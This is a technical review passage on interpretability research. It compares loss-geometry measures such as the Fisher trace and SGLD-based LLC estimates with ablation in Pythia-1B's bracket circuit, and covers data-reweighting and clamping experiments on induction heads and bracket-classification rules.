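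A component's Fisher trace can also change while its own weights stay the same, because the trace depends on the component's input and on how later layers use its output. To separate these influences, Ji and colleagues built hybrid models from neighbouring checkpoints in their sample. The component's own weights accounted for only about a fifth of the changes in the trace. Changes in its input typically accounted for the whole late rise, while changes in its own weights alone would have lowered the trace. This also complicates grouping heads by their LLC curves, since two heads may have similar curves just because their inputs changed in similar ways.

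The count of constrained directions is more specific to each component. Changes in the count had a median correlation of 0.40 with the component's own ablation effects and 0.13 with the median effects of all components. But the correlation with a component's own effects was 0.47 outside the circuit and only 0.09 within it. Ji and colleagues conclude that the circuit's components mostly gained strength along directions that were already constrained, as in the second row of the table above. The count also has no natural cutoff. Raising $\tau r^2$ from $10^4$ to $10^6$ made it roughly 16 times larger, and it kept growing after that.

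The gain Fisher had by far the highest correlation with ablation, 0.97. I wouldn't treat this as much of a success for loss geometry, because both measure the effect of reducing a component's output, slightly for the gain Fisher and completely for ablation. Once Ji and colleagues controlled for the gain Fisher, the Fisher trace had almost no association with ablation (0.07).

At the final checkpoint, they also compared the LLC estimate's ranking of the 144 components with the ranking from ablation. The correlation was 0.64 overall, 0.51 among heads and 0.80 among MLPs. At the temperature they used, the LLC estimate ranks components almost exactly as the Fisher trace does (correlation 0.997), so this result is again about curvature.

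On natural text containing brackets, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among heads it was slightly negative. Ji and colleagues note that they did not identify the circuit on natural text, but this doesn't explain the fall, since neither the LLC estimate nor the ablation effect depends on knowing the circuit. Noise may be part of the reason, because the natural sample had only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the artificial sample. When Ji and colleagues measured weight changes in absolute terms, using a different overall scale, the correlations were 0.86 on bracket strings and 0.56 on natural text. The agreement between geometry and ablation therefore depends on the choice of units, which the theory doesn't determine.

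### Eight heads in the first layer

The eight heads of layer 0 are the clearest case of redundancy in the circuit. At step 32,000, ablating all eight together lowered the correct bracket's lead by 2.80, but the effects of ablating them one at a time added up to only 0.08, so single ablations miss most of the group's effect.

Measuring each head's geometry separately can also miss redundancy between heads. Suppose two heads together produce the output $a+b-ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are weights with trained values of 1. The output stays at 1 if one weight is set to zero but falls to 0 if both are. If $u$ and $v$ are the changes in the two weights, the squared error is $u^2v^2$. This is zero whenever only one weight changes, so the loss has no curvature along either weight alone. The joint curvature is also zero at the trained weights, and the redundancy appears only in higher-order terms.

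In Pythia-1B, changes in the eight heads' summed Fisher trace correlated at 0.71 with changes in the sum of their individual ablation effects, but at only 0.03 with changes in their joint effect. The first correlation measures ablation effects by the divergence of the predictions, and the second by the lead. When both are measured by the lead, the correlations are 0.22 and 0.03, and their confidence intervals overlap. The summed trace therefore fails to track the joint effect, but by this measure it doesn't track the individual effects very well either.

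Ji and colleagues also measured the LLC of all eight heads together. If the heads constrain the predictions in overlapping ways, the joint estimate should be lower than the sum of the individual estimates, as in the earlier example with loss $(u+v)^2$.

| Training step | Fall in lead, all eight ablated | Sum of the eight single falls | Joint LLC estimate compared with the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 | 1.7% lower |
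| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 | 2.1% lower |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 | 5.8% lower |

The final gap is well outside sampling error and has the predicted sign. However, the gap is largest after most of the redundancy between the heads has disappeared, and it could be noise at the two checkpoints where the redundancy is strongest. The joint estimate therefore seems to detect a different kind of overlap from the one ablation reveals. In the $u^2v^2$ example, the gap would even have the opposite sign, because the two weights are constrained together but neither is constrained alone.

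Another measure, interaction curvature, captures the part of the response to changing two components together that neither component's own response can produce. Ji and colleagues computed it for 43 pairs from the circuit, including all 28 pairs of layer-0 heads, and for 43 control pairs of similar types and layers. Over the course of training, they correlated it with the part of the joint ablation effect that individual effects and ordinary curvature could not account for. On three independent batches of strings, the median correlations were 0.16, 0.14 and 0.16 for circuit pairs, compared with about 0.05 for controls.

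The result held up on new strings, so the connection is probably real, but a correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in ranks. The correlation also tracks each pair over time, so it doesn't show which pairs interact most at a given checkpoint. Pythia-1B has 10,296 pairs of components, and a signal this weak would not pick out the 28 pairs of layer-0 heads.

### How far SGLD moves the weights

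LLC estimates usually rely on SGLD to sample weights near the trained ones, so Ji and colleagues checked how near the samples were. They tested five components and the full model at four checkpoints. With the settings from their large sweep, SGLD typically moved weights by 4.8 times their usual size. At the final checkpoint, sampling the full model raised its loss on closing brackets from 1.38 to 10.56 nats, close to the 10.83 nats expected from guessing at random among all 50,304 tokens.

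Localisation in that sweep was very weak, with $\gamma$ ranging from 0.012 for a single head to 0.1 for the full model, so they repeated the test using the standard settings of a widely used LLC estimation library, with $\gamma=100$. At the smaller of two step sizes, the weights still moved a distance of about three times their usual size, and no run ended inside the region where predictions stay the same. SGLD also partly trained the model on the bracket strings, so the average loss fell below its starting value in nearly every case. This made the LLC estimates negative, which is impossible for a true LLC.

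The size of the noise explains much of this. Each step adds random noise to every weight, and with weak localisation the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{\eta s}$ after $s$ steps of size $\eta$. For a single head in the sweep, 160 steps of size 0.000025 give a standard deviation of 0.063, while a typical weight in Pythia-1B is about 0.024. Stronger localisation limits the movement to about $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$, but limiting it to 5% of a typical weight would require $\gamma$ to be about 700,000. At that strength, the pull toward the trained weights overwhelms the gradient of the loss, and the samples are essentially random noise around the trained model.

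Moving this far makes the estimate depend more on higher-order terms in the loss. If the loss is $u^2/2+u^4$, random changes with a standard deviation of 0.1 give an average of 0.005 from the quadratic term and 0.0003 from the quartic term. With a standard deviation of 3, the averages are 4.5 and 243. In Pythia-1B, the estimates from the SGLD sweep likewise correlated with the quartic coefficient (0.50, after controlling for the Fisher trace) and had almost no correlation with the trace itself. But the quartic coefficient mostly follows a trend shared across components and doesn't indicate a component's role in the circuit.

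This strengthens the doubts about reading SGLD estimates in earlier work on Pythia as the exponent in the volume law, but it doesn't make the estimates useless. In the same sweep, SGLD estimates tracked how well a probe could read the distance to the last open bracket (0.46), which none of the local measures did. They tracked its overall level but not its changes between checkpoints (0.02), so this is weak evidence about when the variable formed. The result also doesn't undermine the head types found from LLC curves in the 3-million-parameter transformer, which ablation and attention patterns supported independently.

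The problem may also be smaller in studies with other settings. Wang, Donoway and Murfet used $\gamma=50{,}000$ for their 9-billion-parameter reward model, which limits the noise to about 0.0045 per weight, or roughly a fifth of a typical weight in Pythia-1B. Baker and colleagues used $\gamma=300$, which allows about 0.06, but whether that is large depends on the size of the weights in their much smaller model. For the Pythia models, *Towards Spectroscopy* used a version of SGLD that adapts the step size for each weight using RMSProp. Ji and colleagues tested only SGLD without this adjustment.

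*From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark of sampling methods, had already found that plain SGLD can return plausible but inaccurate LLC estimates with no obvious warning. The RMSProp version was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and failed visibly when the steps were too large. But a stable sampler can still move too far. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) chooses settings that keep sampling stable across checkpoints and leaves the robustness of this procedure to future work.

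Nobody seems to have published a reply to Ji and colleagues yet. The best defence of earlier estimates is probably that a 0.02-nat limit is too strict, because larger disturbances, such as ablation, can reveal structure that tiny ones don't. It is also fair to object that bracket strings are a hard case for SGLD. Pythia-1B never trained specifically on them, so its weights are far from a minimum of that loss, and the negative estimates might not appear on ordinary training text. Either defence would be stronger if researchers routinely reported how far their samples move the weights and the predictions.

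### Could geometry alone have found the circuit?

A researcher probably could not find the circuit from the Fisher traces alone, and would have trouble even listing its components. At the final checkpoint, three of the circuit's heads in layers 7 and 14 have traces between 0.047 and 0.050, while two of the five randomly chosen control heads have higher traces, 0.058 and 0.065. At step 32,000, when the layer-0 heads were highly redundant, their traces ranged from 0.014 to 0.036, overlapping with the controls' range of 0.014 to 0.023.

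The most promising hint comes from the SGLD sweep, despite its excessive range. At the final checkpoint, all eight layer-0 heads were among the 23 components with the highest estimates, which might have led someone to ablate them together. But every later layer can use what layer 0 writes, so these heads may rank highly because of their position rather than a shared function. Comparing these estimates with the same heads' estimates on unrelated tasks would help distinguish the two explanations.

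Even a perfect ranking wouldn't show what the components do. Ji and colleagues randomly changed the weights of head 14:1 and examined how its output changed. On bracket strings, the part of the change inside the three-dimensional answer subspace alone produced 67% of the effect on the predictions, compared with 3 to 4% for random subspaces of 94 dimensions. This is good evidence that the loss constrains this head largely through the answer it writes. But they could run the test only because they had already identified which directions represent the answer.

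The study also doesn't compare the circuit with SAE features, so it provides no evidence that those features would have missed it. Geometry could still help choose which components and checkpoints to examine, but zero ablation already ranks components with one altered run of the model for each, which takes much less compute than sampling. A geometric method would justify the extra compute only if it found groups that single ablations miss, and the local measurements did not do this on the eight layer-0 heads.

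## Changing the training data to change the structure

An ablation shows whether a finished model depends on one of its parts. Researchers can also change the training data, train the model again and see whether the part still forms. Suppose someone claims that a group of heads forms because text often repeats itself. Ablating the heads can show that they help to predict repeated text, but not why they formed. Training a new model on text without repetition can test the claim, because the heads should be weak or missing if the claim is true. Retraining also lets the model learn another way to do the job, which ablation does not.

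The basic prediction in this test is too easy, because almost any theory of learning implies that a model trained without repeated sequences will be worse at continuing them. A positive result is stronger evidence if using the theory led to a better choice of data than a simple rule would have, if the model kept its other abilities, or if rival theories predicted a different result.

### Running susceptibilities in reverse

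Susceptibilities measure how a component responds to a small shift in the data. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet turn this around by choosing the response they want and calculating the shift that should produce it. Leaving out a constant factor, the two directions are

$$d\mu = \chi\,dh, \qquad dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}.$$

Here $dh$ lists the changes in the data, $d\mu$ lists the changes in the structural measurements (such as each head's estimated LLC), and $\chi$ is the matrix of susceptibilities. $\chi^{\dagger}$ is its pseudoinverse, which extends the inverse to matrices that are not square.

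For example, take two heads, A and B, and two kinds of data, repeated sequences and word endings:

$$\begin{pmatrix} d\mu_A \\ d\mu_B \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} dh_{\text{repeats}} \\ dh_{\text{endings}} \end{pmatrix}.$$

Inverting the matrix shows that raising A by 3 without changing B requires adding 2 units of repeated sequences and removing 1 unit of word endings. This changes A by 4 − 1 = 3 and B by 2 − 2 = 0. Adding 1.5 units of repeated sequences alone would also raise A by 3, but it would raise B by 1.5.

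When there are many more kinds of data than heads, many different shifts would produce the desired change, and the pseudoinverse gives the smallest. For example, if a single head responds to two kinds of data with strengths 3 and 4, the smallest shift that raises it by 5 is 0.6 for the first kind and 0.8 for the second.

Some target changes require much larger shifts in the training data than others. In the two-head example, adding one unit of both kinds of data raises both heads by 3, while adding one unit of repeats and removing one of endings moves each head by only 1, in opposite directions. In the 3-million-parameter transformer, the first principal component of the responses accounts for 95.75% of the variance and the second for 2.24%. The square root of their ratio is about 6.5, so a change along the second component requires a shift about 6.5 times as large as an equal change along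 the first. Errors in the estimates grow by the same factor, and the formula is exact only for very small shifts.

### Speeding up and preventing induction

Wang and Murfet first applied the method to the second component, which contrasts induction patterns with word endings. When the target lies along a single component, the formula simplifies to reweighting tokens by their scores on that component, so this experiment doesn't test whether the inversion can separate several effects.

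1. They measured susceptibilities on enough text for about 4,000 training steps and gave every token a score on the second component. Tokens in induction patterns tend to have strongly negative scores.
2. They multiplied the loss on tokens scoring below −2 by 0, 1, 2 or 4, left tokens scoring above 0 unchanged, and interpolated in between. With a maximum weight of 4, for instance, a token scoring −1 has a weight of 2.5.
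3. They trained four new models at each setting for up to about 20,000 steps, repeating the same text.

A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Weights of 2 and 4 made them form earlier and gave them higher prefix-matching scores. Models with unchanged weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern, which is some evidence that the two kinds of head develop as one unit.

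A weight of 0 also somewhat shifted the heads' responses to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. Previous-token heads may help with some of those patterns, so the loss of induction may not be the only reason these heads weakened. On the original data, the models with unchanged weights had the lowest loss and those with a weight of 0 had the highest, so strengthening induction also raised the loss.

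Another limitation is that the second component mostly separates the two layers across all 16 heads, so moving along it is not the same as strengthening the induction circuit. The experiment mainly confirms that the component identifies the right data, and is weaker evidence that it identifies the right group of heads.

### Simpler ways to choose the data

Wang and Murfet compared their weights with ordinary training but not with a simple rule for finding repetition. The missing comparison matters because choosing the tokens took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

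*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* used a simple rule to greatly reduce a model's ability to copy. It trained a 1-billion-parameter model with the Pythia settings and ignored the loss on every token that completed a pair of tokens from earlier in the passage, which removed 31.7% of tokens from the loss. In a control model, the same number of tokens were removed at random. After 5,000 steps, accuracy at continuing a repeated string of random tokens was 93.7% with ordinary training, 93.5% with random removal and 13.3% with the rule. Only one head in the model trained with the rule reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at any point in training, compared with 12 of the 128 heads in the ordinary model.

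The rule also largely preserved other abilities. On 34 tasks whose answers the model could not simply copy, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing", the model trained with the rule averaged 19.5% accuracy, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the answer did not happen to appear among the examples, the model trained with the rule did better, by 22.1% to 15.1%. These results come mainly from one seed, though two further runs and a 2.8-billion-parameter model showed similar trends.

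In the study's model trained with the rule, six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the logit of the token they should have copied, so attention scores may not reliably identify induction heads. Wang and Murfet also used attention scores to identify these heads. Accuracy on repeated random strings would better test whether the extra heads in the reweighted models perform induction.

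A different approach is to rank training samples by their influence on a particular head. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did this for Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, using

$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla f,$$

where $L(z)$ is the loss on sample $z$, $f$ is a measure of how well the head does its job, and $H$ is the Hessian. All derivatives are with respect to that head's weights. With one weight, suppose the slope of the sample's loss is −4, the curvature is 2 and the slope of $f$ is 3. Giving the sample slightly more weight moves the trained weight upward at a rate of 2, so $f$ rises at a rate of 6.

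Chen and colleagues deleted or duplicated up to 10% of the training samples during the period when induction heads form. Deleting the most influential samples delayed the formation of the heads, duplicating them sped it up, and doing the same to random samples had almost no effect. The most influential samples were highly repetitive and included LaTeX, XML and strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". A simple count of repeated sequences would probably have found many of them.

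Their most useful result for identifying functional units is that samples chosen for one induction head affected the other induction heads about ten times as much as they affected non-induction heads. This overlap groups heads by what makes them develop, and the researchers confirmed it by retraining. Induction heads were already a known group, but the same procedure could test an unfamiliar one if someone can define a score for what one of its heads does.

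The influence formula uses no structure in the loss beyond its curvature. If the loss is exactly quadratic and $f$ is linear, a susceptibility computed for $f$ equals this influence up to a constant factor. *Patterning*'s success on induction is therefore not good evidence that researchers need singular learning theory to choose the data.

Chen and colleagues also claim to have causal evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning, because the two improved and worsened together. They used Olsson and colleagues' loss-based measure of in-context learning. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* found that a similar measure mostly reflects copying, and that the sudden improvement seen in ordinary training disappears on tokens the model can't predict by copying. The two studies are compatible if induction heads cause the copying part of in-context learning and much of the rest can develop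 without them.

The only direct comparison between susceptibilities and a simple rule used the 9-billion-parameter reward model. Wang, Donoway and Murfet tried reweighting the training pairs by length alone, with weights of a similar size. This overcorrected the preference for long answers, so the model did better on Hard questions than on Easy ones. It also hurt performance on a second benchmark far more than the susceptibility weights did. Those weights had a correlation of only −0.23 with the difference in length, so they reflected other information that helped.

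The same study shows that the method can protect only what someone has listed. Accuracy on Easy questions that sound dangerous but are harmless fell by 44 points in a version with three targets. A version with fifteen targets, which separated those questions from the other subjects, reduced that fall to 1.7 points, but accuracy on the second benchmark fell by 4.3 points, about three times as much as before. In the two-head example, the calculation left B unchanged because B had its own row in the matrix, whereas a third head without a row could have changed by any amount.

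### Choosing between two bracket rules

In one experiment, Wang and Murfet train small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. Under the Nested rule, every closing bracket must match an earlier opening one. Under the Equal-Count rule, a string needs only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Only the test contains strings such as "))((", which satisfy Equal-Count but not Nested. A model that has learned Nested rejects these strings and scores near 1, while one that has learned Equal-Count accepts them and scores near 0.

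According to the theory, the LLCs of the two rules predict which one a model will learn. If two solutions fit $n$ examples equally well and their LLCs differ by $\Delta\lambda$, Bayesian inference favours the one with the lower LLC by odds of roughly $n^{\Delta\lambda}$, ignoring smaller terms. With the 200,000 examples used here, a difference of 0.5 gives odds of about 450 to 1. Data that raise one rule's LLC should therefore steer training toward the other rule.

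Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings and compared three models that had learned Nested with three that had learned Equal-Count. Two kinds of string stood out, both invalid under either rule. "Almost nested" strings are valid except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one type and tend to break the nesting rule early, as in "))(())". The researchers generated thousands more of each kind, used them to replace other invalid strings, and trained 100 models on each new dataset.

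| Training data | Intended change in LLC | Measured change in LLC | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Higher for Nested | Higher for Nested, almost none for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Higher for Equal-Count | Lower for both, much more so for Nested | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 models learned Equal-Count. This is a better test than removing repeated text, because the rules agree on the added strings, and it isn't obvious that such strings should make models worse at checking nesting. The other dataset also moved the models in the predicted direction, but the LLC of Equal-Count fell, although it was predicted to rise. Wang and Murfet suggest the change in data was too large for the linear formula.

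Another explanation doesn't involve the LLC. The two example strings contain the same brackets in a different order. In "(())))", nothing is wrong until the last two brackets, so adding strings like this to the training data rewards a model for getting the final count right. In "))(())", the first bracket is already wrong, so a model can reject the string by checking the order. These differences predict both shifts. To separate the explanations, researchers could add other strings whose numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two, chosen without using susceptibilities. They could then check whether changes in the LLC predict the results better than this account does.

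Wang and Murfet acknowledge that their argument rests on the hypothesis that gradient descent finds the solutions Bayesian inference favours. The original runs give some reason to doubt this. Models trained on the same data learned different rules, and earlier work on the task found that the random starting weights affect which rule a model learns. The Bayesian odds don't depend on the starting weights, so if gradient descent followed those odds and the LLC difference were substantial, nearly every run should have learned the same rule.

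This assumption matters a great deal for explaining why the method works, but little for the practical claim that the new data change what models learn, which the retraining tested directly. Susceptibilities describe the region around a finished model's weights, but the researchers used them to choose data for a new model from its first training step, when its weights were very different. The method could work simply because the finished model's responses show which examples are relevant to a skill, even if gradient descent doesn't follow the Bayesian odds.

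### Shrinking one fin and growing another

Wang and Murfet also tried to alter the spacing fin, the protrusion of spacing tokens in the UMAP picture of the 3-million-parameter transformer. They chose these changes to the training data by hand, without using susceptibilities.

To shrink the fin, they replaced every run of spaces in the training text with a single space. When they plotted the new model's responses to the original text, the tokens that had formed the fin were scattered near one end of the plot. Both plots used the original text, so the difference must come from the model. The new model's loss was slightly worse on the original text and almost unchanged on text without long runs of spaces, so the damage was fairly specific to those runs.

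To create a new fin, they gave each closing curly bracket in the training text a 50% chance of becoming a run of up to 50 brackets. A fin of brackets appeared, ordered by how many brackets came before each one. This evidence is weaker because they plotted the new model's responses to the altered text, which contains long runs that are rare in the original. The original model might also show a fin on that text, and plotting its responses would show whether it does. Neither experiment identifies the heads responsible for the fins.

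### Holding parts of a circuit fixed during training

Changing the training data affects the whole network at once. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues instead intervened on particular computations during training. They trained a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer on sequences such as "A 0 B 1 A", where the letters stand for images and the correct answer is the label 0.

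Ablating heads in the finished model gave a misleading picture of what each could do. Removing the strongest second-layer head cost only about 1 percentage point of accuracy, and removing any other had almost no effect, yet several of the others could perform well on their own. The researchers then trained the model from scratch eight times, each time with a different second-layer head as the only one switched on. Every version learned the task, though more slowly than the full model. The extra heads therefore speed up learning but are not needed for the finished skill.

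To find out why induction appears suddenly, Singh and colleagues used clamping, holding one computation at its ideal output throughout training while the rest of the network learns. As a simple example, suppose a model must make the product $abc$ equal 1, with loss $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$, and all three numbers start at 0.1. The gradient pushes $a$ upward with strength $bc(1-abc)$, which is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are clamped at 1, the push is 0.9. Without clamping, learning is slow at first because each part is of little use until the others work, but it accelerates as improvements in each part help the others learn.

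| What the researchers clamped | How the rest of the network learned |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A plateau, then a drop in loss over about 200,000 iterations |
| One previous-token head's attention | A similar plateau and drop |
| The whole first-layer step | A plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label | A short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| Finding the right label | Smoothly, with no plateau |
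| The first-layer step and copying | Almost smoothly |

They conclude that three parts interact: the first-layer step, matching the query to the right key, and copying the label. Matching and copying use different weights of the same induction head, so the usual division into heads does not separate these two functional units.

Changing the training data gave separate evidence for the division between matching and copying. Using more kinds of image slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while using more labels slowed copying but not matching. Measuring only the whole induction head would have shown a delay in both cases without revealing which part caused it. These changes are more informative than removing all the induction data because each was predicted to affect the two parts differently.

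Tests on checkpoints from ordinary training could not make the same distinction. When Singh and colleagues supplied the correct attention pattern at each checkpoint, copying still seemed to appear suddenly, even though it develops smoothly in training runs where everything else works from the start. A sudden change in one component's score may therefore reflect a delay elsewhere in the network.

Singh and colleagues could not do their clamping by reusing first-layer weights from another trained model, because models trained from different seeds store the same information in different directions. They had to specify the ideal attention patterns and outputs themselves, which they could do because they already understood the circuit and had designed the task. To clamp an unfamiliar group of heads, a researcher would first need a hypothesis about what each part computes.
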